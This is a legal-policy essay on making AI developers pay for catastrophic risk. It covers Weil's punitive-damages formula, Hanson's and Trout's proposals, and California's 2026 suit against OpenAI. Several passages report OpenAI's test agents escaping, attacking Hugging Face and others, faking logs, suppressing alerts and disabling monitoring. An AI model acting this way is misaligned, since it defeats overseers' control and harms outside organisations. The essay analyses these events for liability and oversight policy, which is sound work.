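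The formula also creates an abrupt cutoff between one injury and none. If the company halves the number of injured participants without making the system any safer, the 50 who are still injured receive $40 million each and the company pays the same $2 billion. If only one person is hurt, and loses $500, that person receives the full $2 billion, but if nobody is hurt, the company pays nothing.

### Estimating the catastrophic risk

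To estimate N, Weil suggests that evaluators list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if it could. For example, if they put the chance that a system could help make a dangerous virus at 2 percent and the chance that it would do so if able at 5 percent, the combined chance is 0.1 percent. If the harm would be $1 trillion, this adds $1 billion to N. An attack on a power grid might add another $400 million. The sum would be a lower bound because evaluators will not think of every possibility.

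The jury must judge the risk as a reasonable person would have judged it before the accident, using what the company knew or should have known. Weil therefore says that evaluators should not raise their estimates merely because the accident happened. Elsewhere he argues that juries will be better informed than regulators because the failure gives new information about the danger. He reconciled the two positions in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. He said the failure can reveal what the developer should have known, but jurors should not read too much into it.

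It is difficult for jurors to judge a risk as it appeared before an accident. People who know that something happened tend to think it was more likely than it seemed beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Reid Hastie and W. Kip Viscusi argued that this makes juries poor at setting punitive damages. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, replied that their evidence did not justify changing the law. The bias could be worse in an AI case, because the jury has to set aside a real accident while estimating the chance of a much larger one that did not happen.

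Weil told Filan that imprecise jury awards are tolerable as long as they aren't systematically biased, because companies will respond to the average award they expect. In *A financial economic theory of punitive damages*, Rhee sees a bigger problem in rare, very large awards, which are hard to predict and push companies into financial distress. Imprecision also lowers the expected payment when some awards exceed a company's assets. Suppose the right award is $20 billion, but half of juries would award nothing and half would award $40 billion. The average award is correct, but a company worth $30 billion can pay only $30 billion, so its expected payment is $15 billion, a quarter too low.

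### When the small harm might never happen

The $20 million in Weil's example is the right amount only if the lawsuit was bound to happen. When the company deploys the system, it doesn't know whether anyone will be injured in a way that leads to a successful claim. If the probability of such a claim is q and the jury awards A, the company's expected payment is q × A. For that to equal the expected catastrophic harm N, the award has to be N divided by q.

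If N is $2 billion and q is 10 percent, the award has to be $20 billion, or $200 million for each participant. If the award were only $2 billion, the company's expected payment would be $200 million, a tenth of the harm it should take into account.

| Chance of a successful claim | Award needed for full deterrence | Award per participant | Expected payment if the award is only $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
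| 100 percent | $2 billion | $20 million | $2 billion |
| 50 percent | $4 billion | $40 million | $1 billion |
| 10 percent | $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million |
| 1 percent | $200 billion | $2 billion | $20 million |

Economists use the same division to justify punitive damages in ordinary cases. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability for harm it caused. Suppose the blasting contractor's rocks break windscreens worth $500 each, and only one car owner in four finds out who was responsible. That owner should receive $2,000, of which $1,500 is punitive, so that on average the contractor pays for all the damage its rocks cause. In Weil's case, the missing payments are for a catastrophe that has not happened, rather than for harm already done.

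Whether Weil's formula divides by q depends on how a court reads CT, which he defines as the total *expected* payable harm. Before deployment, a 10 percent chance of a trial that does $10 million of harm gives an expected harm of $1 million. A participant's $100,000 is a tenth of that, so the award is a tenth of $2 billion, or $200 million, which matches the table. But his worked example divides by the $10 million of harm that actually occurred, and he later says that estimating CT is "really just a matter of" how much compensable harm the system has done. On that reading, the formula doesn't divide by q, and the award is a tenth of what it should be.

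Weil seems to expect q to be high. He told Filan that the scheme needs a high probability that a particular system will produce a payable case before a catastrophe. If that probability is close to 100 percent, the two readings agree. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that the scheme would not work for catastrophic risks that are unlikely to give such a warning. A legislature that adopted the formula could avoid the ambiguity by defining CT as expected harm, but jurors would then have to estimate how likely both the small accident and the large one had been.

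The company would also lose its own assets in a catastrophe, so the award has to cover only the rest of the expected harm. For a company worth $100 billion, the remainder is $1.8 billion, so at a q of 10 percent the award would be $18 billion instead of $20 billion.

Dividing by a small q can make the award larger than the company can pay, which is the problem that the extra damages were supposed to solve. If q is below 2 percent, the award in the table exceeds $100 billion, and a company worth $100 billion cannot pay it. A start-up worth $10 billion cannot pay the award if q is below 20 percent.

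*Noncompensatory Damages and Potential Insolvency* (1994), by the economists James Boyd and Daniel Ingberman, examines extra damages against companies that might become insolvent. Whether the extra damages help depends largely on whether a precaution prevents accidents or only limits their harm. For example, a company worth $50 million might be able to install a cut-off switch that would reduce the harm from an accident from $20 million to $10 million. If the company owes only compensation, the switch saves it $10 million when an accident happens. If the law multiplies damages by five, the company owes $100 million without the switch and $50 million with it. Either amount would bankrupt the company, so the switch is worth nothing to it. But the same multiplier gives it a strong reason to prevent the accident altogether.

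Very large awards could therefore weaken a developer's incentive to limit the damage once an agent has escaped, though the developer would still want to prevent escapes. Faster detection and shutdown would have mattered a great deal in July 2026, so a legislature might want awards to be substantially lower when a company stops an incident quickly.

### Malice and recklessness

Making developers strictly liable is the easier half of the proposal. Weil thinks extending the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities to some AI systems would be a modest step, although courts are unlikely to take it by default. He also thinks strict liability, unlike negligence, gives developers a reason to look for new safety methods.

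Extra damages would need a much larger change. Courts award punitive damages only when the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, and a strictly liable developer may not have been careless. Weil told Filan that recklessness is roughly conduct that even an ordinarily unreasonable person would avoid. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, which he already expects to be hard to prove against AI developers.

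The requirement makes little sense under the deterrence theory, because a company's chance of escaping liability does not depend on whether it acted maliciously. Calandrillo (2012) argues that courts should impose punitive damages even without egregious behaviour when a defendant has previously escaped liability, whether by design or by luck. He adds that a huge award based only on the offensiveness of the conduct can deter too much.

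Many lawyers think punitive damages express society's disapproval. That view also supports the requirement, because a company that took every known precaution has done little to deserve disapproval. The Supreme Court considered Polinsky and Shavell's theory in *Cooper Industries v. Leatherman Tool Group* (2001) and observed that juries do not normally calculate so precisely how large an award must be to deter.

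Courts also can't easily drop the requirement for AI alone. Weil says that strict liability has an existing category that courts could extend to AI, but punitive damages have no equivalent, so a court that changed the rule would change it for hospitals and carmakers too. He therefore thinks legislation is more likely to succeed, though he acknowledges that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue. He hopes that a government considering a ban or pause on advanced AI would see extra damages as a mild alternative. A statute would also let developers know the rule before the first accident, while a court could announce it only afterward.

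### The ratio problem

Even if a state abolished the malice requirement, the constitutional guarantee of due process would still limit punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court told courts to consider how blameworthy the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm to the claimant, and how it compares with the civil penalties for similar conduct.

The punitive award Weil proposes is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a punitive award of $145 million on compensation of $1 million and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. At nine to one, each trial participant could receive $900,000 in punitive damages, or $90 million in total, which is 4.5 percent of the $2 billion Weil proposes. If q is 10 percent, the fully deterrent award would be 2,000 times the compensation.

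Lower courts sometimes allow higher ratios of punitive to compensatory damages. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* (2003), two motel guests bitten by bedbugs each received $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages, about 37 times as much. Judge Richard Posner upheld the award partly because the motel might otherwise profit by escaping most claims. But the motel knew about the bedbugs and rented out the rooms anyway.

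The best precedent for Weil's argument is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993). TXO, an oil company, had used a worthless claim to land to try to avoid paying royalties. The actual loss was $19,000, and the punitive damages were $10 million, 526 times as much. The Supreme Court upheld the award, and its main opinion compared it with the millions the victim would have lost if the scheme had succeeded. The opinion used a West Virginia court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could properly award far more than $10 because of what the bullet might have done. The blasting contractor's windscreen raises the same question, although the gunman's conduct was much worse.

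*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) limited the use of potential harm to justify punitive damages. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit, although it may consider harm to others when judging how blameworthy the conduct was. It also said that the potential harm its earlier decisions had allowed courts to count was harm to the claimant.

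This is a serious problem for Weil because nearly all of the $1 trillion would fall on people outside the lawsuit. A participant's lawyer could still argue that the participant might have died in the catastrophe. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a $20 million award would be only twice the potential loss. The company would reply that the chance of catastrophe was 0.2 percent. Even if the catastrophe was certain to kill the participant, a 0.2 percent chance of losing $10 million is worth $20,000. Adding the $100,000 of actual harm gives $120,000, and the ratio is about 167 to one. A court is also more likely to count the full potential loss in TXO than in the clinical trial, because the defendant's scheme in TXO aimed to cause that loss.

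A statute would help with part of the constitutional problem. Weil argues that a law announcing the extra damages in advance would give companies the fair notice that the Court cares about. Courts also compare punitive awards with civil penalties, and at present a court would compare a $2 billion award with California's maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. A legislature that wanted juries to award large sums could improve that comparison by raising its own fines first. Sending much of the award to the state would answer the complaint that participants receive a windfall. Oregon, where the Williams case began, already takes most of any punitive award. None of these changes would remove the rule against punishing a company for harm to strangers.

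State law on deaths creates another problem because, in almost every state, nobody can claim for the value of the victim's life to the victim. After a fatal accident, the victim's estate can usually claim for medical bills and suffering before death, and relatives can claim for their own losses. Weil points out that if everyone died at once without pain, the legal damages would logically be zero. He doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would go that far, but he thinks states should change the rule because juries would otherwise undervalue the risk of mass death.

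### Cases without a victim

Weil's scheme requires an injured claimant, so it would not have covered the attempted break-in at the UK's AI Security Institute or the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May 2026. If those agents had crashed a stranger's server, the owner could have sued for the repair costs and, if the scheme had been in force, for extra damages based on a share of the whole catastrophic risk.

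The victim also has to want to sue. A small company might prefer a quiet settlement, particularly with a developer whose products it uses. Weil expects some of this uncertainty to average out over several cases. He and Filan agreed that ten cases in which damages could be paid would give developers a clearer signal than one, although Weil added that, in principle, developers expecting a case could be enough.

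*Litigating Catastrophe*, an article in the California Law Review, warns that lawsuits can make catastrophic risks worse. It argues that lawsuits help when no regulation addresses the risk, when the defendant created the risk and was not trying to reduce it, and when the suit targets the underlying cause. A lawsuit over an escaped agent would usually meet the last two conditions. Whether it met the first would depend on how strong the new state and European rules turned out to be.

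### Hanson's checklist

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler calculation in his Overcoming Bias post *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, its values change without its owners noticing, and it kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger is real and cost little if it isn't. He reasoned that each such disaster probably has many milder versions, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. Making owners pay for these, and pay more the closer they came to the full disaster, would give owners a reason to avoid it.

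Hanson's formula is D = (M + H) × F^N, where D is the total damages and H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers choose M, which must be above zero, and F, which must be above one. N is how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm. The conditions are that the system was improving itself, was acting as an agent, had a wide scope of tasks, intentionally deceived someone, was negligently monitored, underwent a great change in values, fought its owners for control of itself, and stole other people's property.

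In the clinical trial, the system acted as an agent, deceived people and escaped its monitoring. If these three conditions make k equal to 3, and M is $10 million, then M + H is $20 million, and F must be about 4.6 for the damages to reach Weil's $2 billion. A fourth condition would raise the damages to about $9.3 billion.

In the attack on Hugging Face, the damages would depend heavily on how many conditions apply. At least four arguably do: the models were agents, they faked some of their logs, OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring, and they took private data. A claimant could also argue that the agents had a wide scope of tasks and that they fought for control, since they took over parts of OpenAI's own network. If Hugging Face's losses were $10 million, an illustrative figure, the damages would be $9.3 billion with four conditions and $200 billion with six.

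Weil told Filan that he finds the formula arbitrary, because it gives every condition the same weight and treats matters of degree as yes-or-no questions. Hanson meant the formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil doubts that it would limit it much. Filan suggested looking for a simple rule that approximates Weil's own formula, and Weil agreed that legislators could write one into a statute if somebody devised it.

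Because M is always above zero, even a trivial injury would cost the company a substantial sum, and the total would not depend on dividing by a tiny number. But the formula applies to harms, so an escape that harmed no one would again go unpunished. Hanson later added that most of the extra money should go to a much more diffuse group than the victims. He would also make insurance compulsory. In a reply on LessWrong, also called *Foom Liability*, the writer first took the idea for a near-total ban on advanced AI, then came to prefer it to a ban, with the most ambitious developers carrying $10 billion to $100 billion in insurance.

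### Trout's objections and the nuclear model

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) makes four objections to Weil's scheme. The scheme would use punitive damages in an unprecedented and possibly unconstitutional way. Small harms correlated with catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Courts' estimates of the correlation would be improvised and vary widely. Finally, the signal to developers would be so indirect that some might spend money on good lawyers instead of safety.

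Weil replies to the third objection that any policy on catastrophic AI risk requires an estimate of the risk, and that a regulator has to make it earlier and with less information than a jury. This is a fair point, but a regulator can apply one estimate to every company, while two juries might reach very different figures for the same model. The fourth objection is weaker than it looks, since large companies hire good lawyers under any system of liability and still take precautions. But it is stronger here than elsewhere, because a developer could win by showing that the catastrophic risk was small, without having made anything safer.

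For catastrophes that insurers can cover, Trout proposes special liability rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, no matter who was using the model. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance up to the cap. He argues that a cap far above what developers could otherwise pay would improve on the current system, but that raising it much beyond about $200 billion would make companies do less without making them more careful.

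He also thinks insurance corrects a bias in who builds the most advanced systems. The developers that move fastest are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimates the item's value. An insurer with its own money at stake would make them face a more realistic estimate of the danger.

Trout took this model from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents. Each reactor's operator has to buy private insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceed that insurance, all the operators contribute to a shared fund. Together these cover roughly $16 billion. Operators aren't liable beyond that, so the public in effect carries the risk of anything larger.

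One encouraging result for safety is that nuclear insurers send specialist engineers to inspect plants, and operators who belong to the industry's mutual insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects them. Trout describes an episode, involving no court or victim, in which the institute shared its unheeded warnings with a utility's board and the NRC, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

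Price-Anderson has a special category, the "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", in which operators give up many of their legal defences. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC decided that the accident did not qualify because it had not done enough damage outside the plant. Insurers still paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Since the best-known American nuclear accident fell outside the category, a similar category for AI, such as Trout's, could easily exclude most escapes, even though Trout's would count events that could have been catastrophic but weren't. A victim would still need to have suffered some harm to claim anything.

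Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI. He says it worked alongside detailed regulation that made nuclear plants safe but almost entirely stifled the industry's growth. Nobody knows how to write equivalent rules for advanced AI, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. He thinks a cap on liability makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Trout answers that the cap would do little harm, since a company cannot lose more than it has. That is right about a company acting alone, but less so about investors who might refuse to fund a developer with unlimited liability.

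### Paying before anything happens

For risks too large for insurers, Trout proposes that any developer training a model above a set amount of computing power pay the government a fee for indemnity. The fee for each training run would reflect its estimated chance of disaster. He criticises the equivalent fee for nuclear plants, which multiplied a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, because it gave operators no reason to be careful once they had chosen the plant's size.

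The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including developers, and a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward honest answers. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. If 30 percent of experts say the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 1,000, but on average they had predicted that only 15 percent would, that answer is surprisingly common and the experts who gave it earn a reward. Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answer when setting its fee and ensuring that independent experts form the large majority.

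The fees would pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add money to projects with several backers. Under the formula he favours, a project would receive $4 million if two developers each gave $1 million, but the government would add nothing if one developer gave $2 million.

A fee avoids the division by q. In Weil's example, the developer would pay the expected $2 billion before deployment, even if nobody was hurt or sued. Weil objects to such taxes because nobody can yet judge how risky a system is before it fails. A fee based mainly on computing power would also charge a careful developer as much as a careless one. Extra damages would match the developer's risk better, but they might never be owed.

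Near misses would affect the fee indirectly, because experts who had read about an escape would probably give higher estimates in the next survey. Since Trout recommends tying the fee to computing power, rivals of the developer that let its agents escape would probably pay more too. This might lead developers to press one another for better containment, but the careless developer would bear only part of the cost of its mistake.

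### Would insurers charge for a near miss?

A near miss produces no claim, but it can change an insurer's estimate of future claims, just as a driver who has twice swerved off an empty road is a worse risk than one who hasn't. If insurers covered AI catastrophes, a developer whose agents had escaped might pay a higher premium the next year, without any court deciding what could have happened. But the insurer would first have to learn of the escape. Nuclear insurers learn of near misses partly by inspecting plants, and an AI insurer would need similar access to a developer's test logs.

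Researchers disagree about whether insurers would do this work. Trout argued in 2025 that insurance can make companies safer when market forces do little to discourage a catastrophe, as he believes is true of frontier AI, but he does not expect this to happen by default. He recommends a legal requirement to insure against catastrophic risks only, with one specialised insurer for the few leading developers, ideally a mutual that they own together. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer.

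Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more doubtful in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), which draws on the record of cybersecurity. Trout himself cites cases from other industries in which insurers cut prices to win customers, or encouraged them to avoid liability by ticking boxes and hiding information. A single mutual insurer would remove the pressure to cut prices, and its members would have a reason to ask about one another's near misses because each would help pay for the others' disasters. But the members would also be competitors with trade secrets to protect, and they would control the body meant to discipline them.

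Insurers could not cover Weil's extra damages in some states, including California and New York, which do not let them pay punitive damages. An insurer there would have no reason to charge for the risk of a $2 billion award. A legislature adopting Weil's package would need to lift the ban on insuring punitive damages, or the insurance would cover only the $10 million of ordinary compensation in the clinical trial.

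The larger limitation is how much insurers will cover. Weil told Filan that insurance policies currently tend to stop at about $10 billion. He would start with a low cut-off between insurable and uninsurable risks and raise it for any developer that showed it could buy more cover. With a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an insurer covering the first $10 billion expects to pay $20 million, which is 1 percent of the expected harm. If an escape led the insurer to triple its estimate of the risk, the premium would rise by about $40 million before overheads. With $100 billion of cover, the increase would be about $400 million, but nine-tenths of the expected harm would still be uninsured.

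## What existing law can do after an AI incident

Extra damages and compulsory catastrophe insurance are still proposals, so anyone seeking legal consequences for the escapes of 2026 had to rely on law made for careless drivers, hackers, polluters and dishonest salesmen. Much of that law requires a victim with a real loss. A near miss has no such victim, and the victim of a lesser incident may be reluctant to sue. California has therefore based its case against OpenAI on two older laws that protect the public at large.

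### Claims by victims

The owner of the broken windscreen can sue the blasting contractor for negligence and recover the price of a new one. Hugging Face had to hire forensic specialists and rebuild machines, so it could bring the same kind of claim against OpenAI, but it would face two difficulties.

One is the type of loss. *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) concerned businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. The California Supreme Court held that they could not recover purely financial losses in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. OpenAI could argue that the cost of cleaning up after a data theft is also purely financial. Hugging Face could answer that agents running their own code on its servers had interfered with its property.

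The other difficulty is proving carelessness. OpenAI says every major lab has the same problem, and common practice in an industry is evidence of what reasonable care requires. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that METR and similar organisations have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. But courts do not always accept common practice as reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios, but the owner was still liable. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

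Hugging Face had indicated that it would not take legal action, according to Tyler Whitmer, founder of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), in California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). Nvidia had also just agreed to buy the company. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had responded to the attack by calling for AI safety work to be open and collaborative, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Many victims of a small loss would also not sue, since a lawsuit against a large company can easily cost more than the loss.

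People who suffered no loss can rarely claim damages in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court allowed those 1,853 to seek damages but turned away the other 6,332, because they had faced only a risk of harm that never materialised. The Court compared them to a woman who drives home safely a short distance ahead of a reckless driver, a near miss that in its view gives her no claim.

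Even after the ruling, someone who faces a substantial and imminent risk can ask a federal court for an injunction, and state courts do not have to follow the federal rule. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), California's supreme court allowed people to claim money for a risk. Neighbours of a landfill had drunk water contaminated with toxic waste but had not developed cancer. The court held that they could recover the cost of medical monitoring if the exposure made it reasonably necessary. A company whose network an AI agent had entered might argue by analogy that it should recover the cost of searching for hidden damage. Even if it succeeded, it would recover only that cost, which is tiny compared with the harm the agent might have done.

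### Computer-crime law and the problem of intent

Breaking into a computer is a crime even when the intruder does little damage. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A victim can also sue if it lost at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating the intrusion and repairing the system. Hugging Face would probably meet that threshold easily.

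Intent would be much harder to prove, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. The agents did seek access deliberately, and some noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. But an AI agent is not a legal person, and no court appears to have decided whether an agent's aims count as those of the company running it. The Act also bars civil claims over the negligent design of software, which is close to what OpenAI's critics accuse the company of.

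Repeated escapes make it harder for a developer to claim it lacked intent. American courts often treat people as knowing something if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. A developer whose agents had broken out of the same test twice might be in that position the third time. A prosecutor would still have to prove what particular managers knew, and those who handled OpenAI's server crash on July 4 did not understand what the agents had been doing.

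LASST sued OpenAI on September 29 in San Francisco Superior Court, relying on California's anti-hacking law, which California Political Review also describes as a ban on intentional access. Only the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data can sue directly under that law, and LASST says that, to its knowledge, no AI agent has hacked LASST. It argues instead that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which more people can enforce, by breaking the anti-hacking law. Whitmer said the same reasoning would apply to incidents at other AI companies. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

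### Strict liability and the autonomy defence

Strict liability would make arguments about care and intent unnecessary, but a court would first have to accept Porcaro's view that advanced AI is an abnormally dangerous activity. Even then, under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. For example, the contractor is strictly liable if a rock goes through a windscreen, but not if a delivery van knocks over a cyclist.

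If a court called advanced AI abnormally dangerous because it might kill millions of people, OpenAI could reply that the theft of four code repositories has nothing to do with that danger. A court could avoid this objection by treating cyberattacks as the danger instead. But one of the usual tests is whether reasonable care could remove the risk. OpenAI has said that better monitoring would have caught the agents, which suggests that care could have removed much of the risk. Stronger evidence of negligence therefore weakens the case for strict liability.

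Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot avoid liability on any of these claims by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore cannot use this defence for its agents' actions, but it can still argue that it did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. A hacking claim also still requires proof of intent. Because AB 316 applies only where a claimant alleges harm, it can help after a lesser incident but not after a near miss.

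### California v. OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. It also alleges that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems.

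Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". He argues that OpenAI knew its models could carry out cyberattacks and behave unpredictably, but removed their safeguards for the tests and ran them in an environment with exploitable flaws. He adds that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. OpenAI describes the attack as unprecedented. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a contractor who skips a safety check can foresee throwing a rock onto the road even if he has never done so before. Foreseeability matters here partly because AB 316 still lets OpenAI dispute it.

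The state's allegations vary in how much evidence is public.

| What the state alleges | What supports it so far | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days | OpenAI admits the attack, and METR studied it | Very little |
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | OpenAI's technical report describes warnings in May, June and early July | Whether a careful company would have stopped the tests |
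| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | The state says that OpenAI told it so | How many of these incidents affected outsiders |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | OpenAI admits that it left a monitoring system off | Which statements were false, and whether they were likely to deceive people |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | The state describes receiving blog posts and redacted documents | OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |

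IBTimes UK notes that the 80 incidents are losses of control that the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, says the state also alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. If that is right, it would help the state argue that OpenAI's public account was misleading, though a company is not normally obliged to publish every internal failure.

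Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists some of the other incidents, including those at RubyGems, a repository of software packages, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and DseWiki, a German website. Agents also gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. California says that OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations of intrusions, and that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

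OpenAI's complaint that the state has singled it out is more an argument about fairness than a legal defence, since a careless company usually cannot escape liability by showing that others were careless too. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri also pointed to the company's technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta defended the suit again in his newsletter on November 22, according to The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. By early December, it appears that no court had ruled on the claims and OpenAI had not formally answered them.

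### Why neither claim needs a catastrophe

In California, a public nuisance is something that is harmful to health or obstructs the use of property, and that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger. If a contractor's blasting keeps throwing rocks onto a public road, the authorities can ask a court to stop it before anyone is hurt.

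The state's best precedent is probably *People v. ConAgra* (2017). The companies in that case had promoted lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous, and a California appeals court upheld an order that they pay to find and remove it from older houses. The court explained that abatement is meant to remove a hazard that threatens future harm, while damages compensate for past harm. Bonta could use the same reasoning to justify an order over possible attacks on power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospitals and financial institutions, which Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack* lists among the concerns in his case. According to IBTimes UK, the state would argue that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

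OpenAI has some good responses to a public nuisance claim. It could argue that the nuisance has ended, which would leave nothing to abate, and it says it has strengthened its safeguards since July. The state will point to OpenAI's October disclosure that agents suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. OpenAI could also question whether intrusions into a few dozen organisations affect a considerable number of people. A court would have to decide how much weight to give the risk to hospitals whose systems no agent has entered.

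Some judges are also wary of extending nuisance law to new problems. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. That decision does not bind California's courts, and OpenAI's situation is closer to a traditional nuisance, in which a business's own activity affects other people's property.

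The Unfair Competition Law covers any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To argue that a practice is unlawful, the state has to show that it violates another law. If the state relies on the anti-hacking law, it will face the same problem of intent as LASST. Arguing that a practice is unfair can involve weighing its harm against its benefits, which again raises the difficulty of estimating harm that did not happen.

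The "fraudulent" argument avoids both problems. A public prosecutor has to show that statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone lost money. Suppose the contractor advertises that it checks every charge but skips half the checks. It has broken the law even if no rock has ever left the site. Only this one of the state's arguments would easily fit a pure near miss, such as the attempted break-in at the UK's AI Security Institute. It works only against a company that made a promise, so it would not reach a developer that had said nothing about its test environments. Prosecutors in the Davis-Besse case also found it easier to punish false statements than the danger itself.

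### The size of the fine and the reach of the order

The state is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be at most 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. That is less than half the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

The law does not define a violation, so courts decide how to count them based on the facts of each case. In a 1973 case about encyclopaedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person to whom the sellers had made misleading statements, rather than one for each statement. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), which concerned pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted misleading marketing communications. The trial judge found about 275,000 violations and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each, about $344 million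 in total. An appeals court reduced this to $302 million.

| If a court counted | Violations by each defendant | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that OpenAI reported to the state | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Californians who saw a misleading safety statement (assuming a million) | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The last figure is an upper limit that judges are unlikely to approach. They have to consider how serious and persistent the violations were, whether they were wilful, and what the defendant can afford. But the table shows that the state could win a large penalty only by arguing that OpenAI misled the public. The fine would then depend on how many people read OpenAI's statements, and very little on how dangerous the agents were. A developer with a popular product and a minor escape could owe more than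 a little-known developer that nearly caused a disaster.

The state also wants disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. This could be worth more than the penalties, but it would be hard to calculate because the agents were being tested and the unreleased model had no customers. A court would have to work out how much OpenAI saved by testing carelessly, or how much earlier it released its products as a result.

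The injunction may therefore matter most. A judge could require OpenAI to keep monitoring switched on during cybersecurity tests, to isolate test environments more strictly, or to let an independent expert check both. OpenAI could not end these requirements whenever it chose, as it could with its voluntary pauses. Intentionally violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law carries a civil penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts separately. The maximum for one continuing breach is about $2.2 million a year, which OpenAI could easily afford, but judges can also punish violations as contempt of court.

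An injunction has to be specific enough for the company to know what it must do. A file from LabMD, a medical laboratory, exposed details of about 9,300 patients on a file-sharing network. Nobody showed that a criminal had used the data, so the case was close to a near miss. In 2016 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decided that the exposure was itself a substantial injury and ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable security programme. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out the order because it did not tell the company what "reasonable" meant. California will have the same problem when drafting injunctions. An order to "prevent loss of control" would be too vague, but a list of technical measures might be out of date within a year.

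### Can advocacy groups sue?

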